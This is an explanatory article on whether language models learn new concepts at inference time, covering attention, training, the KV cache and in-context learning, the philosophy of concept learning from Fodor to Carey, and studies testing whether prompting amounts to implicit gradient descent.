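# Inference-time learning versus training: does reasoning at deployment create new concepts?

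## What is the difference between training a model and using it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set during training and which ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. The model still adapts to what it reads. For example, a user can define a made-up word, ask for a sentence that uses it and get a sensible one back, without any change to the weights. Researchers disagree about whether a model in use only draws on what it acquired in training or can arrive at something that training never supplied, perhaps even a new concept. Much of the argument depends on mechanical facts about what changes in a model and for how long.

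### From text to a prediction

A model takes in text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The fragments can spell out anything, so the software can break even a word nobody has written before, such as "screeg", into tokens from its vocabulary. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights in 96 layers and represents each token with 12,288 numbers at each layer.

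Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which lets one position in the text draw on earlier positions. For every token $i$ the layer multiplies the token's numbers by weights to get three new lists: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

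$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. After "she swung at the ball with the", the numbers for "bat" take up something from "ball" and "swung", and so come out different from the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves. The layer's other job is a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately.

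The model computes the proportions $a_{ij}$ afresh for each text, so they are not weights in the sense that matters here, although people often call them "attention weights". The weights are the fixed numbers that turn a token into its query, key and value.

The pattern of values at a layer is the model's internal representation of the token, or of something larger that the values encode. Nobody writes these representations by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers may detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine them into faces. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model converts the values at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token.

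### How training changes the weights

Training needs a measure of error and a way to reduce it. Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ that multiplies its input $x$. If $w=0.5$, $x=2$ and the right answer is $y=3$, the model outputs 1 and the squared error is $(1-3)^2=4$. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is $2(wx-y)x=2(-2)(2)=-8$, which is negative, so a slightly larger weight would lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small distance in that direction. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.05, the new weight is $0.5-0.05\times(-8)=0.9$. The output is now 1.8 and the error is 1.44, which another step would reduce further.

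A language model does this for all its weights together, and its error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 for the right token gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. Brown and colleagues used learning rates from 0.0006 for their smallest model down to 0.0001 for one with 13 billion weights, so any single passage of text changes the weights only slightly, and lasting knowledge builds up over a very large number of passages.

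The first and largest stage, pretraining, applies this procedure to general text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pretraining current systems takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as medical reports or model answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the training process updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

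### What happens in use

Inference means running a finished model, with no such update. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book for engineers, compares the memory needed to train and run a model with 13 billion weights. Training might take about 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the optimiser's data and 2.5 terabytes for intermediate values. To run the model, an operator stores one 26-gigabyte copy of the weights and no gradients.

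The context, which is all the text that the model can read at that moment, does change. The model reads the prompt and produces a token; the software appends that token to the text, and the next forward pass includes it. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software saves them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value") instead of recalculating them each time. For each new token, the model computes a query and compares it with the stored keys. In the same chapter's example, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes, a quarter as much as the weights.

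The cache is a memory in the sense that it holds the results of earlier computation, which later computation depends on. But the text and the weights determine everything in it. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the same weights produces the same cache again, apart from rounding. Its entries also depend on the text that came before them. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a mathematical comparison of learning from context with learning by fine-tuning, notes that removing a passage therefore requires recomputing every cache entry after it. Blocking attention to the passage itself would leave its influence in those later entries.

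In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples or explanations in its context, while its weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues illustrated it with a prompt that gives an instruction to translate English to French, then a few English words with their French equivalents, and ends with "cheese =>". The model continues with the French for cheese. They called a prompt with several examples few-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with only the instruction zero-shot. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning then required thousands or more. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

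The use of the term "in-context learning" has since changed. As *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes, practitioners often use it when a model seems to pick up a new task from the prompt, although the original definition did not require anything to be new. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from supplied material, reserves the term for examples that show a task pattern, and uses "context learning" for taking in new knowledge and reasoning with it. According to *CL-bench*, the knowledge in context learning is new, but the model already has the ability to reason with it.

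A model can also add to its own context. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out as tokens and then reads back. Researchers first got this behaviour by putting worked examples or the words "Let's think step by step" in the prompt; developers now train models to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line. A reasoning system wrote down a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean. Once "coffee beans" was in the context, later forward passes could attend to it just as if a user had typed it. The input to a fixed set of weights can therefore include material that no person supplied,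 which is one reason we can't tell what a model can reach just from knowing that its weights are fixed.

### One invented word, two routes

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up words, such as "to screeg", defined as to swing a sword at something. Given that definition and a few earlier word-and-sentence pairs in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The grammar is a little off because the definition calls for a direct object, but the model produced a past tense that it had not been shown. The evidence is slight because the team tried only a handful of words in one sitting, though they left out no failures.

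A developer can instead write some sentences that define "screeg" and use it, then fine-tune the model on them. This means running the sentences through the model, measuring the error on each next token and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. After enough steps, "screeg" makes text about swords more probable even when the prompt doesn't define it. Let $D$ be the material about the word, $Q$ a later question and $\theta$ the original weights. Prompting uses $p_\theta(Q\mid D)$, with the original weights and the material in the context. Fine-tuning moves the information into new weights $\theta_T(D)$ and uses $p_{\theta_T(D)}(Q\mid\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that the material is no longer in the context.

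Defining a word in the prompt works immediately and doesn't change the weights. Once the definition is dropped from the context, or a new conversation starts, "screeg" is a meaningless string again. Other users don't benefit from the definition either. An operator can serve 240 requests together from one copy of the weights, but each request has its own cache, so the definition is available to only one of them. Fine-tuned weights keep the word until someone changes them again, and everyone served by that copy gets it. But fine-tuning can also damage old skills, because all the model's abilities share those weights. Specialists call this catastrophic forgetting.

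That contrast is real but less sharp than it first seems. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a method that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers representing that word, leaving the rest of the model frozen. This is training by gradient descent, and the result lasts, but the model's output is identical to the original's whenever the new word does not appear. In GPT-3, one new word would add 12,288 numbers to the existing 175 billion.

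Neither training nor prompting guarantees that a model can use a new word freely. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) replaced ordinary words with a blank token and asked models to define it from a single sentence. Given "he is always well-" followed by the blank, which stood for "groomed", a standard version of Meta's Llama-3 8B answered "a type of wug", a nonsense word from a classic linguistics experiment. A version fine-tuned to learn words from context answered "well-dressed", so training had improved the model's ability to learn from a prompt. This test is easier than learning a new concept, because the model had surely met the idea of grooming before and lacked only the label. *KoAGE* (2026) used real Korean words coined after the models' training data ended. When the task was to say how a word had been formed, including a definition in the prompt raised accuracy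 on these new words above accuracy on older ones. With familiar words, the models tended to keep their existing analysis even when a correct definition contradicted it. A model's answer therefore depends on both the prompt and what its weights already hold.

The weak point of training is retrieval, because a model can have information in its weights without being able to use it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a fact makes it available mainly through requests like those in the training data. For example, a model trained on dictionary entries for "screeg" might complete another such entry but fail when a user asks what the knight did with his sword.

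### Where a deployed system can hold something new

Commercial products wrap a model in further software, so they can store new information in more places than the two routes suggest. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for AI assistants, uses the example of a user called Sarah who prefers code examples to prose. A product might store that preference as a line of text, as an adjustment to the weights, or as hidden values that usually vanish when the session ends. Text in the current conversation and text in a saved file last for very different lengths of time, so it makes sense to count them separately, which gives four places.

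| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, including the KV cache | Internal values from earlier computation | Usually until the session ends | One conversation | Discard the cache and rebuild it from the remaining text |
| Text in context | The prompt, documents and the model's own output | As long as the text stays within the model's limit | One conversation | Delete the text and recompute what followed |
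| Saved notes | Text or records outside the model | Across sessions | Any session that loads the note | Edit or delete the record |
| Updated weights | Changed numbers in the model or in a small add-on module | Until a further update | Everyone who uses that version | Hard to isolate; may need retraining |

Saved notes affect the model only as text that the software puts back into the context. Some experimental systems go further and update a few weights during use, which is called test-time training.

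Surveys of this field classify memory differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates hidden states from weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts both under "parametric memory", so the term covers a cache that disappears in an hour as well as a permanent edit. A system said to have formed a new parametric memory may therefore have only a temporary cache, with no change to its weights. Han and colleagues also point out that operators can inspect an external note, trace its source and log its deletion, and that these things are hardest to do for information inside the model.

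A system can also change after it is deployed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often keep a released system current by fine-tuning it further and by connecting it to databases of recent facts. If a product handles a new idea in October that it could not handle in June, its users generally cannot tell from its behaviour which of the four places accounts for the difference.

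### Why people disagree

Can adaptation during use give a system a concept that its training did not? Brown and colleagues recognised this problem at the start and did not take a side on whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks from training. They thought it was a matter of degree. They wrote that the model must have learned translation in pretraining, while defining nonsense words was among the most likely cases of learning from scratch.

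Part of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Sewon Min, a researcher interviewed for The Gradient's 2023 review article *In-Context Learning, In Context*, said that if learning means gaining an ability the model did not have before, it has to involve gradient updates, and whatever happens in use is a consequence of pretraining. It follows almost automatically from that definition that a model does not learn in use. Someone who counts any new and systematic behaviour as learning will find it in every successful prompt. The review took no side, partly because a large model's training data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them.

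Theorists have not settled the matter. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what is known about how language models work, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that researchers struggle to fit into a single framework.

The transcript does not show whether "screeg" was a new concept for GPT-3 or a new name for a combination of old ones. The word was new to GPT-3, but swords and swinging were not, and the definition consisted entirely of familiar parts. Brown and colleagues added that the same doubt applies to people, since it is not clear what humans learn from scratch and what they learn from earlier examples.

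## What would count as a new concept?

The invented word "screeg" has a real counterpart in "fierljeppen", a Dutch sport in which competitors jump to a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far away as they can on the other side. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) uses the sport as an example of learning. Most readers come away with a rough idea that they lacked a minute earlier, although they already knew about canals, poles and jumping. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for fifty years about whether people in such cases learn a new concept, and one famous answer is that nobody ever learns a concept at all. Two people who disagree about what language models can learn may therefore agree about the evidence and differ only over what a new concept is.

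### A concept as a role in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is an influential philosophical view that the part a concept plays in thinking makes it the concept it is. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes this role as covering perception, thought and decision-making. It includes both what a symbol has done so far inside a computer or a brain and what it would do in other circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example that having the concept "vixen" means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

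By this standard, a system has the concept of screeging if it will infer that a person who screegs has a sword, or that a bystander should step back. One good sentence using the word is weak evidence, since most of the concept's role lies in inferences that nobody has tested yet.

Gilbert Harman set out the view in a 1982 paper. In a later restatement, in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he includes relations to things in the world, past and future, in a concept's role. Other supporters treated the role as wholly internal to the thinker. A language model that reasons correctly about swords would meet the internal version's standard. Whether it would meet Harman's depends on whether text by people who have handled swords connects the model to swords in the right way.

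It is also hard to say how much of a concept's inferential role counts. If every inference counts, a reader who learns that tournaments ban screeging has a new concept of screeging, and any informative prompt creates many new concepts. Counting only some inferences requires a criterion for choosing them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected this approach. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing one of his books, quote his thesis that having one concept never requires having any other. Fodor (2004) used "pragmatism" to mean the idea that having a concept is largely knowing how to do something. In his view, making many correct inferences is at most a sign that someone has the concept.

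### Fodor's argument against concept learning

Fodor made his best-known argument on this subject in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an internal language, with basic symbols and rules for combining them, and asked how anyone could add to it. Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it is and test them against evidence.
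2. A learner can only test a hypothesis that she can already express.
3. If the concept is complex, the right hypothesis combines concepts she already has. Learning it adds nothing to what she can express.
4. If the concept is primitive, no combination of her other concepts expresses it, so the right hypothesis would have to contain the very concept she is trying to learn.
5. Therefore nobody learns a primitive concept, and no learning increases what a mind can express.

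Laboratory studies of concept learning fit this account well. Suppose an experimenter tells a learner that a small blue circle and a large red square are "daxes", but a large blue square is not. If she considers "small", "red", "small and red" and "small or red", she can eliminate all but the last. She has found out which concept "dax" stands for, but she must already have had the concept "small or red" to consider it. Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning.

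The same point holds when the learner deals in probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after data $d$:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis that starts with $P(h)=0$ stays at zero whatever the data. Evidence shifts belief among the hypotheses already in the space and never adds new ones. Some theorists describe prompting this way, as a shift of belief among tasks that a model learned in training.

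But Rule and Piantadosi note that the argument covers training too. A neural network's architecture determines which settings of the weights are possible, and training only selects among them. Taken strictly, Fodor's argument rules out new concepts from training as much as from prompting. Anyone who says that a deployed model can't form new concepts because its hypothesis space is fixed has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the training run that produced the model. The most plausible explanation is that the two differ in degree, since training searches across settings of the weights, whereas a prompt can draw out only what one setting allows.

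Fodor allowed that people could acquire concepts without learning them, for example through a bump on the head or brain surgery. He counted a concept as learned only if it was rationally connected to the evidence. Someone who saw a swan and came away with the concept of Saturn would not have learned that concept.

He later changed his mind about complex concepts. In 1981 he suggested that a mind might at first have a combination of concepts only as a hypothesis, which memory, perception and other reasoning could not use. Confirming the hypothesis would make the combination available to all of them, and that would count as real learning. By 2008 he had decided that nobody learns complex concepts either. Margolis and Laurence reply in *Learning Matters* that he failed to establish this, and that the biological process he proposed instead of learning is unworkable.

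Fodor also thought that most single words express primitive concepts. Together with the argument above, this led him to conclude that people are born with the concept of a carburetor, and presumably of fierljeppen. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, but Laurence and Margolis admit in *Radical Concept Nativism* that it has been difficult to say exactly where the argument goes wrong.

### How a child might learn to count

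The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied to Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), which she later summarised in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011). Her main example is number. Infants can track up to three or four individual objects. They also have a sense of approximate quantity, though it is too coarse to separate 10 from 11, and they have the distinctions that languages mark with singular and plural. None of these abilities lets them represent exactly seven.

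Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four", but at first the words have no more meaning for them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means first and take the other number words to mean something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". A child who knows only "one" and "two" can't fetch five toys on request, even if she can recite past five.

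Then she notices that the words she has learned for small groups are also the first words in the list, and that each step along the list goes with one more object. She extends this rule to the whole list, which is how "seven" gets its meaning. She reaches this point a year and a half to two years after she first recites the list.

Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It depends on placeholders, which are symbols whose meaning at first comes mostly from their relations to one another. An infant's concepts can't express "seven," so the child doesn't define the word in terms of them. Carey's evidence that the change is systematic is that children either pass all three of these tasks or fail all three: fetching the right number of objects, estimating the size of a group, and saying what happens when someone adds one.

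Adults learn from placeholders too. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote a passage in Carey's book about physics students, who learn how force, mass and acceleration relate before they can define any of them in terms they already understand. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* similarly claims that statistics students can learn that two technical quantities vary inversely without knowing what either one is. A definition made up of unfamiliar terms can therefore be a starting point for learning. A language model can write such placeholders in its chain of thought, but it may never learn what they mean.

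In a commentary printed with Carey's summary, the psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos note that bootstrapping starts from concepts the child already has and reaches the later ones by steps that a mind can compute. They ask why those steps don't amount to a translation of the later concepts into the earlier ones. If they do, the new concepts could have been expressed in the old ones all along. Rips and Hespos would give up the claim that the earlier and later systems can't be translated into each other.

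This is a serious objection to that claim, but a weaker one to the idea that the child has gained something. The counting list came from adults, so not everything that went into the process was already in her head. And a two-year-old may not be able to follow a recipe that a psychologist could write down. Carey says that the child creates symbols for information that previously existed only as constraints on her mental computations. For example, an infant who matches two groups item by item treats two and three differently without having a symbol for either.

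The other puzzle is how to tell a new concept from a new belief. Someone who discovers that daisies cause hay fever has not changed what "daisy" means. Carey answers that a concept's meaning depends partly on what it refers to and partly on certain central inferences, but neither she nor anyone else has a complete account of which inferences those are. So a claim that a model has changed its concept of something, rather than learned a fact about it, will usually be open to dispute.

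Other critics of Fodor agree with Carey that people can learn new primitive concepts, but think her account of how they do it is too narrow. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that people can do it without bootstrapping. Weiskopf (2008), in *The origins of concepts*, sketches several mechanisms that would produce new primitives, and argues that these mechanisms count as learning because there are rational reasons for using them.

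### Recombination and extension

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, most fully in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established style or set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For instance, dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines led to new geometries. Boden also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. A model could form a concept that its training never supplied, even if people had used that concept for centuries.

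Language models can clearly combine concepts. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks readers to imagine a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies, which nobody needs to learn anything to picture. In *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*, Lynn (2026) discusses how natural the blends produced by language models can seem, and asks whether they arise the way human blends do.

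Byrnes contrasts this kind of mixing with linear algebra, where matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors all depend on one another. A small example shows what the matrix adds. Someone with school algebra can solve $2x+y=5$ and $x+2y=4$ to get $x=2$ and $y=1$. The concept of a matrix turns the four coefficients into a single object:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This object takes any pair $(x,y)$ to another pair, $(2x+y,\;x+2y)$. We can now ask which pairs $A$ stretches without changing their direction. It takes $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$, which is three times as long, and it leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. Mathematicians call these pairs eigenvectors of $A$, and we can't ask about them until we treat $A$ as an object in its own right. The microphone doesn't lead to any comparable line of questions.

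A new concept can also make an old question unanswerable. Carey notes that a child who thinks of numbers as counting numbers can always ask which one comes next. Once the child understands fractions, that question has no answer, because there are always more numbers between any two.

In the strict sense, the matrix is a recombination, like the microphone, rather than an extension of the hypothesis space, because a mathematician can define it using only numbers, lists, addition and multiplication. The same is true of most concepts in mathematics, so "the model only recombined what it had" is a weaker criticism than it sounds.

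Rule and Piantadosi doubt that people can gain any more expressive power in theory, much as no Python program lets Python express something it previously couldn't. But they think that building concepts out of simpler ones changes what people can express in practice. They describe a model of word learning in which "x lifts y" is CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), a combination of three basic concepts. Suppose limited time and memory restrict a learner to combinations of up to three concepts. "Anna makes Ben lift the box" needs four: CAUSE, CAUSE, GO and UP. If the learner stores LIFT as a single concept, the same thought needs only CAUSE and LIFT, so the learner can now consider it.

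The theoretical hypothesis space has not changed, but the part that the learner can actually search has grown. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* gives this kind of reuse as the reason people with modest mental resources can develop complex ideas. In a more everyday example from *How to grow a self*, a person who knows about television can consider whether the human figure in front of her is a recording, which would not occur to someone who had never heard of television. Researchers can measure extension in this practical sense by checking which problems a system can solve before and after it acquires a concept.

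### Five tests

The philosophical dispute may never be settled, but it suggests several things to check separately. Suppose a model has just read a definition of "screeg".

1. The system represents the thing. Researchers can tell from its internal values whether a passage describes screeging or some other use of a sword.
2. The representation affects its answers. If they alter those values, the model's answers about screeging change accordingly. A representation that fails this test is inert.
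3. The system can use it in other tasks. Having read a definition, it can also spot screeging in a story or say whether a person could screeg with a spoon. A representation that passes is flexibly deployable.
4. The system can build further ideas on it, such as a set of rules for competitive screeging that lead to new tactics.
5. It persists. The system can still do these things after the definition has left its context.

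Passing a test shows that a system has a concept, but not where the concept came from. To show that the concept is new, researchers also have to run the test without giving the system the definition, and confirm that the training data didn't contain the same idea under another name.

Supporters of conceptual role semantics would want an effect on answers and use in other tasks, because a role consists of many inferences and an internal pattern that does nothing has no role. Harman would also want suitable connections to the world, which none of the five tests covers. Carey's standard is higher, because her evidence about counting rests on success across many different tasks. The concepts that interest her also let children express things they couldn't before, so the fourth test, building further ideas, matters too. Boden's transformational creativity depends almost entirely on that test,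 and the further ideas must have been out of reach earlier.

Fodor would say that a system has the concept of screeging if it has an internal symbol that stands for screeging and takes part in its thoughts, which roughly means passing the first two tests. Passing all five would not persuade him that the system had learned a new concept, since he would say that it must already have been able to express it. He came closest to accepting such evidence in 1981, when he allowed that a complex concept might start out as a mere hypothesis and later become available to the rest of the mind. If the system began to use the concept in other tasks, that would be a sign of this change.

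None of these views requires a concept to last. A person who understood matrices on Monday and lost her memory that night still understood them on Monday. Byrnes is interested instead in learning where each new idea supports the next over years, which requires a system to pass both of the last two tests.

GPT-3's sentence about people who "screeghed at each other" is reasonably good evidence of a new concept, given how small the example is. The definition evidently affected the output, and writing a sentence is a somewhat different task from reading a definition. Nobody examined the model's internal values or asked it to build anything on the idea. The example fails the persistence test because GPT-3 did not retain the word's meaning once the prompt was gone.

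## Is learning from a prompt a form of gradient descent?

Learning from a prompt doesn't last, but it might work the same way as training. Several research groups have argued that when a model reads examples, it does something very like a training step inside the forward pass. If so, learning at inference time might be compatible even with Sewon Min's view that real learning requires gradient updates.

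The claim that learning from a prompt is a form of gradient descent has a weak version and a strong one. Researchers have proved the weak version, which is that some choice of weights makes a transformer's forward pass reproduce gradient descent on a small problem. People often cite evidence for the weak version in support of the strong one, which is that ordinary language models in effect fine-tune themselves on whatever they read, but the evidence for the strong version is poor.

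### Fitting a line inside an attention layer

Most of this work uses linear regression, or finding a straight-line rule from examples, which is a convenient test because statisticians know exactly what the good methods for it compute. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with 9.5 million weights only on this task. Each prompt was based on a randomly chosen linear rule. It listed some inputs of 20 numbers each, along with the rule's output for each input, and then a final input whose output the model had to predict.

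After 20 examples the model's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. After 40 examples it was 0.0006. The model must have been fitting new rules rather than recalling ones from training, because even the closest of its 32 million training rules would leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 rules, it did about as well, although the closest match would then leave an error of about 0.5. The new rules were all linear, however, like those in training.

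How could fixed weights do this? One answer comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose the prompt holds $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, and we want to fit the rule $y=w\cdot x$ by gradient descent. The error is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

and its slope with respect to $w$ is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$. If we start from $w=0$, the slope is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

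$$\hat y=w\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer adds up values, weighting each by how well its key matches a query. If the layer's weights turn each $x_i$ into a key, each $y_i$ into a value and $x_q$ into the query, and then scale the result by $\eta/N$, the output is exactly $\hat y$. This requires linear attention, a simplified version that uses the raw matches without the softmax, the step that normally turns them into proportions adding up to one.

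With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent gives a weight of $\frac{0.4}{2}(2\times1+4\times2)=2$, so the prediction is 6. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies each example's output by the product of its input and the query, which gives $2\times(1\times3)=6$ and $4\times(2\times3)=24$, then adds these to get 30 and scales by 0.2 to get 6.

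The attention calculation also looks like a lookup, in which the layer adds up known answers and gives more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single gradient step from zero is equivalent to it, so both descriptions fit the arithmetic of a single layer. But they think the lookup description is too limited for deeper models, where several layers can revise the answer in turn.

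### What small models learn to do

The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) emphasises. So von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of their hand-built version. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets worked just as well.

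The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way. A learning rate that suits one range of inputs can be wrong for another. Suppose we keep the rate at 0.4 but use the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule as before. One step then gives a weight of $0.2\times(8+32)=8$, so the prediction for 3 is 24 instead of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues tested inputs beyond the range used in training, the trained layer's error grew as gradient descent's did. This is good evidence of a shared method, because two different methods could easily agree on familiar problems but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

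The match is looser in more realistic networks. A stack of the hand-built layers performs one step of gradient descent per layer. But trained models with two or five layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues used a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. For the five-layer model, they had to tune ten extra numbers, which makes a match easier to get. A single layer with the usual softmax did not match gradient descent at all, though two attention heads (separate attention calculations within one layer) can together roughly cancel the difference.

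Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent, and that it can also calculate a regression solution directly, updating it one example at a time. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight-number inputs and compared its predictions with those of textbook methods. The closest match was ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting rule directly. One step of gradient descent matched much less closely. With the stretched examples above, least squares divides $\sum x_iy_i=40$ by $\sum x_i^2=20$ and gets the correct weight of 2 without needing a learning rate.

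The method a model resembled also depended on its depth and on the noise in the data, and the largest models behaved like Bayesian estimators. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which accounts for how the slope changes and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to classification and to softmax attention. So even for regression, the claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent is accurate for one simplified layer but disputed for deeper networks.

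### From toy problems to language models

Researchers trained all these small models on the same kind of task they later used to test them. A language model is instead trained on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges as a by-product. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models work in a similar way to the small models, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what language models do.

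Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that prompting a real language model amounts to "implicit finetuning". They note that gradient descent changes a layer's weights by a sum of products, each made from an input and an error signal. Attention to a set of examples also adds up products, made from keys and values. If we ignore the softmax, we can write the effect of the examples as a change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix. The models they tested do use the softmax, so the derivation is only an analogy for them.

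Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one training step per example. To keep the comparison close, they let fine-tuning change only the weights that produce keys and values.

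Prompting got right 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. This overlap is high because prompting was very accurate overall, so it doesn't show strong agreement between the two methods. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 92.7% overall with prompting and 91.8% on the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning on the same examples scored only 73.9%, against 70.5% with no examples at all. If prompting were a form of fine-tuning, this gap of nearly 19 points between them would need explaining.

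Dai and colleagues also measured how each method changed the output of the models' attention layers, and whether the two changes pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, while random changes scored about zero.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues found a flaw in this measure (*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, 2023). Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to a standard length before subtracting the original output. Because of the scaling, the original doesn't fully cancel out, and what remains makes the two changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way if they are large enough. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

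They then ran the corrected measure on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity to fine-tuning must come from something else.

| Task | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST5 (film reviews, five grades) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
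| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The trained model scored clearly higher on only one task. A second measure, which compared changes in where the model attended, supported the theory more, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five tasks. Deutch and colleagues note that both measures test for a particular correspondence in every layer, so a looser one may still exist. But a similarity that also appears in a model with no ability to learn from prompts can't explain that ability.

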